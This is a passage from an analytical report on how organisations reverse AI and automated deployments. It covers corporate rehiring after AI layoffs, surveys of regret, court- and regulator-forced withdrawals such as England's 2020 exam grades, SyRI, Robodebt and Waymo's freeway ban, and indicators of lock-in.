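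Taco Bell had gone further, putting voice AI in more than 500 drive-throughs before it began to reconsider in August 2025. Its technology chief, Dane Mathews, thought people might do better at busy restaurants with long queues. That change would restrict the AI to restaurants where it works well enough.

### Companies that only seemed to turn back

Lists of companies that brought people back often include some that did not. Information Age, for example, names IBM as having rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources division with AI. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, and that the company had hired more people for different jobs, in programming and sales.

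The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that IBM, Salesforce, Google and Meta had added undisclosed numbers of workers in redefined roles to help steer their AI services. These hires may well show that the companies underestimated how much supervision AI needs. But hiring someone to check a chatbot's answers leaves the task with the chatbot, and the new job depends on it.

In 2026, after overspending on AI coding tools, Uber capped how much each employee may spend on them per month, according to TechSpot. Its developers had never left, so the company was limiting its spending on AI rather than bringing people back.

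### Why these decisions were cheap to reverse

The failures were easy to see. A driver who gets the wrong meal finds out at the next window, and a bank with too few staff to answer its calls has a queue the same day. The companies also bore much of the loss, in refunds, overtime and annoyed customers, so they could have reason to bring people back without a court or regulator forcing them to.

They also still had people who could do the work. Klarna's suppliers employed more than 2,000 agents on its account, and McDonald's had staff at every window. Commonwealth Bank was lucky to discover its mistake before the 45 had gone. If redundancy pay came to 30,000 dollars a person and recruiting and training a replacement cost 15,000, cutting the jobs and then refilling them would have cost about 2 million dollars. Meta is letting experienced moderators go in many languages at once, so replacing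 them would cost far more.

Finally, these companies could bring people back without outside approval. McDonald's only had to write to its franchisees, whereas American mortgage lenders had to wait for a regulator, two loan buyers and the investors to act before they could use a different credit score.

However, complaints only reveal mistakes that customers can recognise. When Klarna's bot gives someone the wrong reason for a refusal, the customer has little way of knowing and probably won't complain. A company could therefore bring people back to handle the irritating failures and leave the AI in charge of work where its mistakes are harder to notice.

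### What surveys of regret and rehiring measured

A few famous cases can't show how common such reversals are. Several surveys have tried to measure this, and their results are far apart.

| Survey | Who answered | Finding | What the firm sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue, 2025 | Over 1,000 senior managers | 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted wrong decisions about it | Workforce-planning software |
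| Robert Half | 2,000 hiring managers | About 29% had rehired for the same roles they had cut | Recruitment |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | Companies that had made AI layoffs | About a third had refilled 25–50% of the jobs, and another 35.6% more than half | Services for laid-off staff, paid for by employers |
| Gartner, October 2025 | 321 customer service leaders | 20% had cut staff because of AI | Research and advice for executives |

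People often quote Orgvue's 55 per cent as the share of employers who regret AI layoffs, though the Washington Times credits the figure to Forrester. It applies only to those who had made such layoffs, so it amounts to about 21 per cent of everyone Orgvue asked. Managers who admit a wrong decision may mean that they dismissed the wrong people, or too many, and may still be content with the AI.

Robert Half's 29 per cent includes companies that refilled one job as well as those that refilled a hundred. TechSpot's account also doesn't establish whether AI was the reason for every cut. The managers' explanations are more useful than the total. Around 40 per cent said that AI could not replace institutional knowledge, and 38 per cent had underestimated how much human quality control it needed. Careerminds got a much higher share partly because it asked only companies that had already laid people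 off because of AI. Robert Half is a recruiter and benefits if employers believe they cut too deeply, while Careerminds helps employers plan layoffs and benefits if they believe this needs expert help. These interests affect which questions the firms ask and which results they publicise, though they don't make the answers false.

In Gartner's survey of 321 service leaders, 20 per cent, or about 64, had made AI job cuts, so the other four-fifths had none to reverse. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, reports another Gartner survey, of 350 executives at companies with at least 1 billion dollars in revenue. Among the companies that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80 per cent had reduced their workforce. This figure may be higher because these companies were larger and had already chosen automation, and because some may have shrunk for other reasons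 during the pilot. The cuts were about as common at companies with poor returns as at those with good ones, and Gartner's Helen Poitevin thought that many were small and made only once.

S&P Global, which sells financial data rather than recruitment services, found that AI had a modest effect on staffing. De Lima, Johnston and Malin report that the share of companies that cut staff because of AI over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share that added staff because of it. Only 22 per cent of AI projects aimed at full autonomy. Most companies therefore still have the staff they would need to fall back on, for now.

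### Whether the forecasts came true

Two of the most quoted figures are forecasts, although articles often print them beside survey results. Forrester predicted in late 2025 that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they had attributed to AI, and that most would fill the jobs with cheaper workers abroad. Gartner predicted in February 2026 that half of the companies that had cut customer service staff because of AI would refill the jobs under new titles by 2027. The Washington Times reported Gartner's forecast as though it covered all AI layoffs.

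No one can say whether either prediction came true, because there is no reliable national count of people who lost a job to AI and got it back, and a job refilled quietly, abroad or under another title is hard to recognise. The Careerminds results look close to Forrester's prediction, but the survey took place at the very start of 2026, so they describe the effects of earlier layoffs.

New layoffs are easier to track than rehiring. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025, about 4.5 per cent of all cuts, and 49,135 in the first four months of 2026. Even if employers had reversed half of the 2025 cuts, they would have restored about 27,500 jobs, far fewer than they cut in those four months. Employers choose which reason to give, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that some blame AI for layoffs they would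 have made anyway. Still, there is no sign in these figures of a general retreat from AI layoffs.

### Second attempts

The cases so far support the less hopeful reading that companies which appear to turn back are only restricting the AI or waiting for a better version. When McDonald's ended its first attempt, it said it was interested in another. Klarna kept expanding its bot and invested more in the people who handle what the bot can't, which may not count as a restriction.

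Commonwealth Bank is harder to classify. It cut more than 1,000 jobs in 2026 by the union's count, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), though the bank says more than 500 of those affected moved to other roles within it. Most of the cuts with known details were in technology, not phone service. The union accused the bank of advertising similar jobs in India, which the bank denied. This doesn't prove that the bank tried again to replace the 45, but it suggests that the embarrassment of 2025 did not make the bank more cautious about cutting jobs in general. Its competitors were cutting jobs too, and in November a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the four largest banks, with job losses from AI and offshoring high on the agenda, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

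A second attempt to replace staff with AI can succeed where the first failed, because the models have improved a great deal since 2024. It can also draw less attention if the company cuts jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled. In May 2025, while Klarna was hiring freelancers, it told Fortune (2025) that it still did not replace other employees who left. Fortune (2026) reported that about 20 per cent leave each year. At that rate, only about half of today's staff would remain after three years, without any redundancies. At Commonwealth Bank, 45 people with a union could object to a specific decision, but when a company doesn't fill vacancies, there is no such decision to dispute and nobody to reinstate.

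The freelancers may not be much of a fallback either. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said at an event held by the workplace publication Charter that human support would become "VIP treatment" and that Klarna was recruiting some of its own customers to provide it for a few hours at a time. If each worked five hours a week, Klarna would need about 6,800 of them to match the 850 full-time agents it says the bot replaces. Klarna would more probably go back to its outside suppliers, who could find 850 agents today. Whether they could in five years depends on how many other companies still use people to answer customers.

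## Withdrawals forced by courts, regulators and public protest

A company whose AI annoys customers loses some of them, which gives it a reason to bring back human staff. Pupils, benefit claimants and criminal suspects can't switch to another provider. The public bodies that use AI to judge them may save money even when the judgements are wrong, so the pressure to reverse has had to come from courts, regulators and public protest.

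Pressure from courts, regulators or the public ended three public systems: England's exam-grading algorithm, the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI and Australia's Robodebt. None is known to have used machine learning, though people often cite them as failures of AI. England's grades came from a statistical formula, and the other two systems applied fixed rules. They are still useful evidence about reversal because in each a computer took over judgements that people had made.

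### England's exam grades, 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England, including A-levels, which decide who gets into which university. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked every school to estimate the grade each student would have got in each subject and to rank its students. Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020) describes how exam boards then produced the results. They took the school's grades from 2017 to 2019, adjusted them for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order.

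Suppose 20 students at a school take maths, and the school's past results imply 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds. This year's group did slightly better at 16 than earlier groups, so the formula turns one B into an A, leaving 3 As. The student ranked fourth gets a B, even if her teachers are sure she would have earned an A.

The formula could therefore be about right for a school as a whole and still give individual students the wrong grades. When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Groups too small for the statistics kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools, where small classes are more common. Many people concluded that the formula punished poorer students, but Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the reductions were similar across social groups overall, though larger for better-off students at the top grades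 and for poorer students at the lower ones. Private schools can still have had an advantage, since the annex groups students by the deprivation of their area and not by type of school.

Students could appeal only through their schools and on narrow grounds. They protested in the streets instead, and lawyers prepared legal challenges. Scotland had dropped a similar system on 11 August. On 17 August, four days after the results and before a court had heard any of the cases, the government gave every student in England the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

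The reversal was quick because schools had already submitted the teachers' grades, so the exam boards needed no new staff or data. But universities had been allocating places for four days. The admissions service, UCAS, estimated that about 15,000 students rejected by their first choice now had the grades they needed, and some had to wait a year because their courses were full. Grades also rose. TeachingTimes' *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* reports that teachers' grades averaged about half a grade above those of earlier years. Ofqual did not bring grading back to roughly the 2019 standard until 2023.

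### SyRI in the Netherlands

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, linked files from Dutch public agencies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. The law let it use 17 categories of data, including people's taxes, debts, housing and education.

The state told The Hague District Court (2020) that each risk indicator earned a person points, with less probable indicators earning more, and that only totals above a cut-off could lead to a report. One of its examples was a person who received social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. If, hypothetically, this mismatch earned 40 points, renting several garages earned 25, and the cut-off was 60, neither would be enough alone, but together they would produce a potential hit. An analyst checked the hits for mistakes before the minister sent a risk report to the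 agencies, which could use it to choose whom to investigate.

On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, mainly because the state kept the model and its indicators secret. The state did so to prevent people from adjusting their behaviour to them. As a result, outsiders could not check whether the indicators predicted fraud, how many people SyRI had flagged wrongly, or whether it discriminated in the poor districts where the state had used it. The court accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but could not verify this. It left open whether a risk report was an automated decision, a question the EU's highest court later answered for credit scores in the SCHUFA ruling.

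The state had no duty to tell people that it had flagged them, so most of those affected had no decision they could challenge in court. Civil rights groups sued instead in March 2018, and a trade union joined them. The judges refused to hear the claims of two individuals in the coalition but heard those of several organisations. The lawsuit had some effect before the ruling. Rotterdam and other municipalities stopped using SyRI in 2019, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. The state did not appeal the ruling.

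The agencies had a fallback because they had always run most of their joint fraud projects without SyRI. Only 22 of the 160 projects between 2008 and 2014 used it or a predecessor. But the same practice also made it easy to continue with a similar system. The judges struck down the provisions about SyRI but left in force the neighbouring section of the law, which lets the agencies exchange data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that the government kept using a slightly adapted SyRI in low-income neighbourhoods. One of the risk indicators was being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare.

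Some plans for these projects also mentioned a risk model from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Lighthouse Reports describes that model as machine learning. If so, agencies were working with a less transparent system after a court ruled against their system of fixed rules. The social affairs minister responded by announcing an external review.

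The ruling also did not change the situation of the people SyRI had flagged. The court declined to order the state to disclose the model or destroy the data, although the law already required deletion within two years. Wieringa concludes in *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* that much depends on politicians asking the right questions before a system starts, because it is very hard for others to repair the damage later.

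### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was meant to recover overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, which called this "a system of business rules" and said the system could not depart from those rules.

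A hypothetical case shows the flaw in averaging. Someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and then correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights while receiving a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight. Averaging assigns the person an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100, the system calculates an entitlement of only 50 dollars a fortnight and issues a demand for 450 × 13 = 5,850 dollars, although the person owes nothing.

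Officials knew this before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. A government lawyer advised that year that such debts might be unlawful. Officials then removed references to averaging from the proposal that went to cabinet.

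Throughout Robodebt, the department could have fallen back on its earlier practice, in which staff seldom averaged income and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular. The scheme also still needed people, because its online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries.

Recipients could challenge a debt at a tribunal, but each challenge settled only one person's case, and first-level decisions were not published. According to University of Sydney (2023), the government avoided a general ruling by never appealing to the second level. When a test case reached the Federal Court in 2019, the government erased the claimant's debt before the hearing, leaving nothing to decide. It nearly did the same in the next case, Amato, which continued only because the government would not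 pay interest on money it had already taken. In November 2019 it stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income.

The Robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The government repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and settled a class action. A second settlement followed because the Royal Commission had uncovered facts that the first had not taken into account. *Robodebt victims share in millions* (SBS News, 2026) reports that a judge approved the second settlement in June 2026. About 125,000 people will share 475 million dollars, an average of 3,800 each. The total cost to the government now exceeds 2.4 billion dollars.

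The compensation should start to reach people by the end of 2026, about seven years after the scheme stopped, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. It can't restore the years people spent in fear of debt collectors, and some welfare recipients had killed themselves.

### Police bans that were loosened

Facial recognition software uses machine learning to compare a face in an image with a database of photographs, either after a crime or live, as people walk past a camera. In May 2019 San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using it, and other American cities followed. In June 2020 Santa Cruz banned predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

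New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition and predictive policing in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising, its council allowed police to request facial recognition searches when investigating violent crimes. Police then went beyond the new rules. *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (The Washington Post, 2025) revealed that a private network of more than 200 cameras had been sending officers live alerts about wanted people since early 2023, contributing to at least 34 arrests. The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025, and the council then considered legalising live searches.

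From July 2021, local police in Virginia could not use facial recognition without specific permission from the legislature. Only a year later, a new law let them use it for listed purposes. The software must reach 98 per cent accuracy across demographic groups in federal tests, and a match alone does not justify an arrest.

Some police forces banned from using facial recognition have asked other forces to run the searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had requested at least five searches from other agencies since the city's ban, none of which produced a match, and that Austin's police had received results from a neighbouring force at least 13 times.

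Withdrawals forced by courts have not been permanent either. In August 2020 the English Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, mainly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force wrote stricter rules and resumed using the technology in 2022. In January 2026 the British government announced plans to increase the number of police vans with live facial recognition from 10 to 50.

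Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating people suspected of serious crimes. It also prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person, but forecasts of where crimes will happen remain legal. The United States has no comparable federal law, so the rules there still depend on the city and state.

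These bans were fragile partly because police could easily get the tools back. Police forces kept their databases of photographs, and suppliers kept selling the software. Geolitica, which had supplied Santa Cruz under its earlier name, PredPol, closed at the end of 2023, but SoundThinking, another police supplier, took over parts of its business. A ban's drawbacks are also easier to see than its benefits. People can blame an unsolved murder on the lack of software, but they can't identify a person whom the ban saved from a false arrest.

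### Waymo on the freeways

A regulator that has already set conditions for a system can act much faster than a court. On 5 November 2026 three driverless cars from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways by changing the company's permit. The department called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

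Waymo complied with the order and chose to extend the pause to its other markets. The title of Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) is misleading, because the state can only restrict the cars in California. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five areas, two of them in California, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

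The restriction does the company little harm. Its cars can still use ordinary streets, though some trips will be slower, and it continues to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. The department must see evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction, and it has not set a date for doing so.

It may have to be strict about that evidence. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of similar incidents. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and it later resumed the rides. The November incidents suggest that the first correction did not fix the problem.

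The restriction could in principle lead to more deaths if passengers go by ordinary car instead, since Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But that figure covers all its driverless miles, on city streets and freeways, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave when workers are standing in a closed lane.

### Schools

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted student use of generative AI (programs, such as chatbots, that produce text or images). New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

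Schools can easily go back to teaching without chatbots, because teachers did so until a few years ago and most still know how. Compliance will be harder to check. A district can block chatbots on its own computers, but pupils can use them on their phones at home, and teachers often can't tell whether they have. New York has also reversed its policy before. It blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and lifted the ban four months later, saying that its first reaction had overlooked the technology's potential.

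### What made reversal faster

Four conditions seem to speed up the withdrawal of an AI system: the people harmed know they were harmed, someone has the right to bring a case that settles the matter for everyone, the earlier procedure still works, and a single body can be held responsible for the system and can end its use.

| System | People knew they were harmed | Someone could force a general decision | Earlier procedure survived | One body responsible | Time to reversal |
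|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | Yes, all on the same day | Not tested in court | Yes | Largely | 4 days after results |
| SyRI | Mostly not | Yes, interest groups | Yes | Yes, the minister | 22 months after the lawsuit began |
| Robodebt | Yes | Not until late 2019 | Yes | Split between two departments | Almost 3 years after heavy criticism |
| Waymo on freeways | No injuries reported | Yes, the regulator | Yes | Yes | 6 days after the first November incident |

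The table can't show that these conditions made the withdrawals faster, because it includes only systems that were stopped. The exam case also had an advantage that no later case is likely to share. Hundreds of thousands of families received bad news on the same morning, when university places were about to fill. Robodebt's letters arrived over several years, and each recipient could believe the mistake was their own.

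By early 2017, Robodebt's victims were easy to identify, staff could still calculate debts by hand, and ministers had the power to stop the scheme. The Royal Commission concluded that its unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by then. Even so, the government attacked its critics in the media and maintained that nothing had changed, and the scheme continued for almost three more years under successive names. Knowing the victims and keeping the old procedure were not enough to make the government withdraw the scheme promptly.

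The Australian government had promised savings from Robodebt, and welfare recipients bore most of the harm, so it had little reason to withdraw the scheme while it could settle with individuals who complained. The Amato case threatened every debt calculated by averaging income. In the Netherlands, the organisations suing over SyRI were challenging the law itself, so the state could not have ended the lawsuit by clearing one person's file.

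Detroit's police still use facial recognition, although it has met all four conditions. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he had not committed, after software matched a blurred shop video to his driving licence photograph. Other wrongful arrests followed. The victims knew what had happened to them, the police department was responsible, and detectives could investigate without the software, as they had before. Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024. Under the settlement, police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a match, and they must review earlier cases in which they relied on the software.

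The lawsuit therefore restricted the police's use of facial recognition but did not end it. Williams's case proved that officers had trusted a bad match, and the settlement addressed that mistake, but the case did not prove that the city would be better off without the searches. The police valued the searches and had no reason to give them up once the new rules had reduced the risk of another lawsuit.

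## Signs that a deployment is becoming hard to reverse

Seven signs suggest that a deployment is becoming hard to reverse. An organisation can track each of them, but each can raise a false alarm, and the data often belong to someone with no reason to publish them.

1. The fallback's staff or skills are gone. Once people stop doing a task, some leave and the rest lose practice, so going back costs more each month. An organisation can count who could do the task without AI next week and time them on a sample of real work. Its personnel office has the first number, but often nobody has the second because nobody has run the test. The count gives a false alarm if the people still work elsewhere in the organisation, or if a contractor keeps a trained team, as Klarna's suppliers did.

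2. There is more work than people could handle. AI makes each item cheap, so an organisation takes on more items until its old team couldn't cope. To measure this, multiply the items per day by the minutes a person needs for each, and divide by the minutes that the available staff can work. An insurer with 3,000 claims a day, 20 minutes per claim and 100 assessors who each work 400 minutes gets 1.5, so it would need half as many people again. The operator has all these numbers. A high result is a false alarm if much of the work is unnecessary, for example if an office's AI summarises 5,000 emails a day and staff read 200 of the summaries.

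3. Outside rules or contracts name the system. The operator then needs other people's agreement to drop it. Anyone can count the published rules that name a product and note when each could change, but only the parties can do the same for private contracts. A contract that names a product is a false alarm if it ends next month or accepts any approved equivalent.

4. Users refuse to give the system up, or find ways around its removal. They have arranged their work around it and would bear the trouble of changing. Researchers can measure how much pay people want for working without it. After a ban, an employer's network logs show some of the private use, and the supplier's login records show more. The false alarm here is a tool that people simply prefer because it is better, which may be true of coding assistants.

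5. Nobody can list the dependencies or price an exit. Teams connect the system to other software one by one, so the cost of removing it rises without anyone noticing. A manager can ask for a written list and a price, count the days until they arrive, and then switch the system off for an hour to see what the list missed. The information lies scattered among departments and suppliers, and in IBM's survey most executives did not fully understand their own dependencies. Sometimes the cause is only bad record-keeping, and the forgotten connections take an afternoon to replace.

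6. An outage becomes an emergency. Work that people used to finish by hand now stops. The measure is the work lost per hour of outage, compared from year to year, and the operator's incident records contain it. One outage on the evening of a deadline proves little, and some systems, such as a hospital's electricity supply, are so important that any failure is an emergency.

7. Those harmed have no say in the decision. The decider then has little reason to pay for a reversal. Useful measures are the share of affected people who learn what happened to them, the share of complaints that change a decision, and the number who opt out. *The impact of nuance DAX ambient listening AI documentation* (2024), for example, counted patients who refused to let an AI listen to their appointments. Operators hold most of these data, and courts and complaints bodies hold some. People without a vote may still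 have a regulator acting for them, as road workers did with Waymo, so their silence can be a false alarm. It can also be falsely reassuring. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio relaunched a service desk chatbot partly because its opt-out had failed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*.

### How fifteen cases score

The scores below describe each system as it was when somebody tried to reverse it or, if nobody did, in late 2026. They are judgements, and a question mark means the evidence is inconclusive.

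| Case | Fallback gone | Too much work | Rules name it | Users resist | Unknown dependencies | Outage an emergency | No say | Outcome and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned search ranking | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Partly | ? | Partly | Restriction in the UK, 11 years after RankBrain |
| Google's AI Overviews | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Restriction, 2 weeks |
| Automated search for bad posts | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | ? | Yes | Partly | None |
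| YouTube's automated removals, 2020 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Restriction, 6 months |
| Classic FICO | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | ? | Yes | Replacement, 12 years from first review to free choice |
| Coding assistants | No | No | No | Yes | ? | No | No | Replacement, often within 6 months |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Replacement, 7 months |
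| Klarna's chatbot | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | None, but more human agents after 15 months |
| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | None, but job cuts reversed in a month |
| McDonald's voice ordering | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Withdrawal, 3 years into a test |
| England's exam grades | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Withdrawal, 4 days |
| SyRI | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Withdrawal, 22 months after the lawsuit began |
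| Robodebt | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Withdrawal, almost 3 years after heavy criticism |
| Facial recognition in New Orleans | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Withdrawal, loosened after 19 months |
| Waymo on freeways | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Restriction, 6 days |

The state of the fallback, meaning the old way of working, best distinguishes the systems that were withdrawn from those that stayed in use. All five withdrawals happened where the fallback was intact, and none of the four systems that had wholly or partly lost their fallback was withdrawn. Six other systems with an intact fallback stayed in use, so having one did not always lead to withdrawal. The link is partly a matter of definition, because the cost of reversal includes rebuilding the fallback.

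Excess work points to nearly the same cases, so the table can't show which of the two signs matters more. The exception is Robodebt, where staff could hardly have calculated so many debts by hand at the same pace, but nobody had to replace most of that work because it should never have been done.

Resistance from users doesn't show which deployments are hard to reverse. Developers and Pentagon staff resisted withdrawal, but so did the Dutch agencies, the Australian government and the New Orleans police, whose systems were all withdrawn. Resistance may be a better sign of whether a withdrawal will last, since Dutch agencies went on using a slightly adapted SyRI and the New Orleans police got facial recognition back. Harm to people without a say accompanied all three kinds of reversal, and seems to affect who has to force the decision to reverse.

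Rules that name a system can make it harder or easier to reverse. They slowed the replacement of Classic FICO, but in the SyRI case they gave judges a law to strike down. Only one case has a clear yes for outages and only one for unknown dependencies, too few to draw conclusions about either sign.

Fifteen cases is a small sample. If the five withdrawals had occurred at random, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that none of the four systems with a weakened fallback was withdrawn. Someone who already knows how a case ended may also be more likely to see signs that fit the outcome when scoring it.

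The choice of cases is also a problem, because newspapers are much more likely to report that a company has given up its AI than that it has kept it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 deployments end in withdrawal, and that newspapers cover 20 of those 50 but only 19 of the other 950. Someone relying on newspapers would think that about half of all deployments are withdrawn, when the true figure is 5 per cent. Readers can still compare how common a sign is among withdrawn and surviving systems, as medical researchers compare sick and healthy people, but the table can't give the chance that a new deployment with a certain sign will last.

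### Warning measures from other fields

Scientists who study tipping points in lakes, forests and the climate look for slower recovery from small disturbances as an early warning. A marble nudged in a steep bowl rolls back quickly. If the bowl slowly flattens, the marble takes longer to return, and this happens before it can roll out.

The skill model from Park and colleagues behaves in the same way. Suppose that people have their full skill and delegate almost nothing, and then a busy month makes them delegate a little more. The extra delegation dies away at a rate of

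γ (1 − K)

where K is how good the AI is and γ is how fast people adjust. If half of the extra delegation disappears within a month when K is 0.80, it takes two months at 0.90 and four months at 0.95. An office could look for this in its own records. If staff went back to their usual habits two weeks after a rush in spring but took six weeks after a similar one in autumn, the old way of working would be losing its hold.

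For AI at work, this is an idea rather than an established test. It needs records of several similar disturbances, but these may not be comparable because suppliers change their models every few months. It also can't warn of lock-in caused by a single decision, such as dismissing a whole team.

Loss of diversity is a second candidate. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, use "lock-in" for a belief that becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In their model, many users and one language model try to estimate an unknown number. Users make their own measurements and also consult the model, which has learned from what users believe. They take its answer for independent evidence and so count their own opinions twice. The tipping point lies at

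(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ the weight that the model's training gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the model's answer. Up to that point everyone's own estimate ends up correct. Beyond it, the group becomes more and more confident in a false answer. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05 the product is 0.25, which is safe, but with both at 0.2 it is 4. A very large number of users does not guarantee trouble, because people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows.

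Qiu and colleagues had a language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an adviser that had read all their opinions. The variety of opinions fell well before the group settled on an extreme view, so they propose falling variety as an early indicator. They also analysed almost 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The trend in the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages worsened after each of three model updates. But over the whole year variety rose among users of the cheaper model, and when they followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant loss. They call the evidence early-stage.

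The threshold concerns beliefs and can't be applied to deployments, because people compare costs when deciding whether to keep a deployment but not a belief. Watching for lost variety is still useful if variety is measured by ways of working rather than products. Developers, for example, kept switching coding assistants but relied on them about as much as before. The share of work that people still do without AI is a better measure than the number of products in use.

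*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes tracking the share of actions that AI tools start and how often people override them. It predicts that overrides will become rarer where organisations make AI easier to deploy without setting firmer limits on it. But overrides can also become rarer because the AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose staff override 100 of an AI's 1,000 daily decisions, and a year later they override only 20. If the AI's mistakes have also fallen from 100 to 20, staff are as alert as before. If it still makes 100 mistakes, they now miss 80. An organisation can find out which is true by thoroughly checking a random sample of decisions.

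### Spending commitments

By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than 3 trillion dollars to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats such long-lived, expensive assets as a form of lock-in, because infrastructure and supply chains are costly to change once they exist. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a loop in which investment in infrastructure makes more capable AI possible, and the hope of higher productivity attracts more investment. His framework is conceptual and not based on data, but he identifies a real risk that spending will run ahead of any gain in productivity.

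These commitments lock in the supply of AI much more than any single use of it. A data centre that stops drafting doctors' notes can generate computer code the next day. *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest integrated health network, signed a contract in September 2026 for AI note-taking worth up to 775.72 million dollars over five years. Even the full amount is about a four-thousandth of 3 trillion dollars. Cancelling the contract would barely affect the technology companies, and their commitments don't oblige the department to buy anything.

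The spending can still affect single deployments through prices. An owner of half-empty data centres gains from any sale that covers the running costs, so it may cut prices. Reversal was worth 2 million over two years to the managers of the hypothetical call centre, so they would go back if doing so cost 1.8 million. If the supplier then cut its fee by 0.2 million a year, reversal would be worth only 1.6 million and they would keep the system. Investors who want their money back could equally push prices up, which would drive some customers away and make the dependent ones pay more. Because the industry's total spending could move prices either way, the length of a deployment's own contract is a better sign of how hard it will be to reverse.

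### AI note-taking in hospitals

AI note-taking is a useful test case because nobody yet knows whether it will become hard to reverse. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the medical record, which the doctor corrects and signs. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 73 per cent of hospitals in a 2025 survey of 2,203 used such tools. A year earlier, 32 per cent had used generative AI of any kind, and another 25 per cent had planned to.

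Doctors can have an AI scribe without depending on it. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) found that the tool quickly reached nearly all eligible doctors in one large academic network. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned — in a good way*, reports that it reached 48 per cent at Stanford, where executives had expected 30 per cent by then. But Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* summarises a study of five academic institutions in which only 32 per cent of those with a scribe used it in more than half of their visits. The others still wrote at least half of their notes the old way, so the fallback was in daily use.

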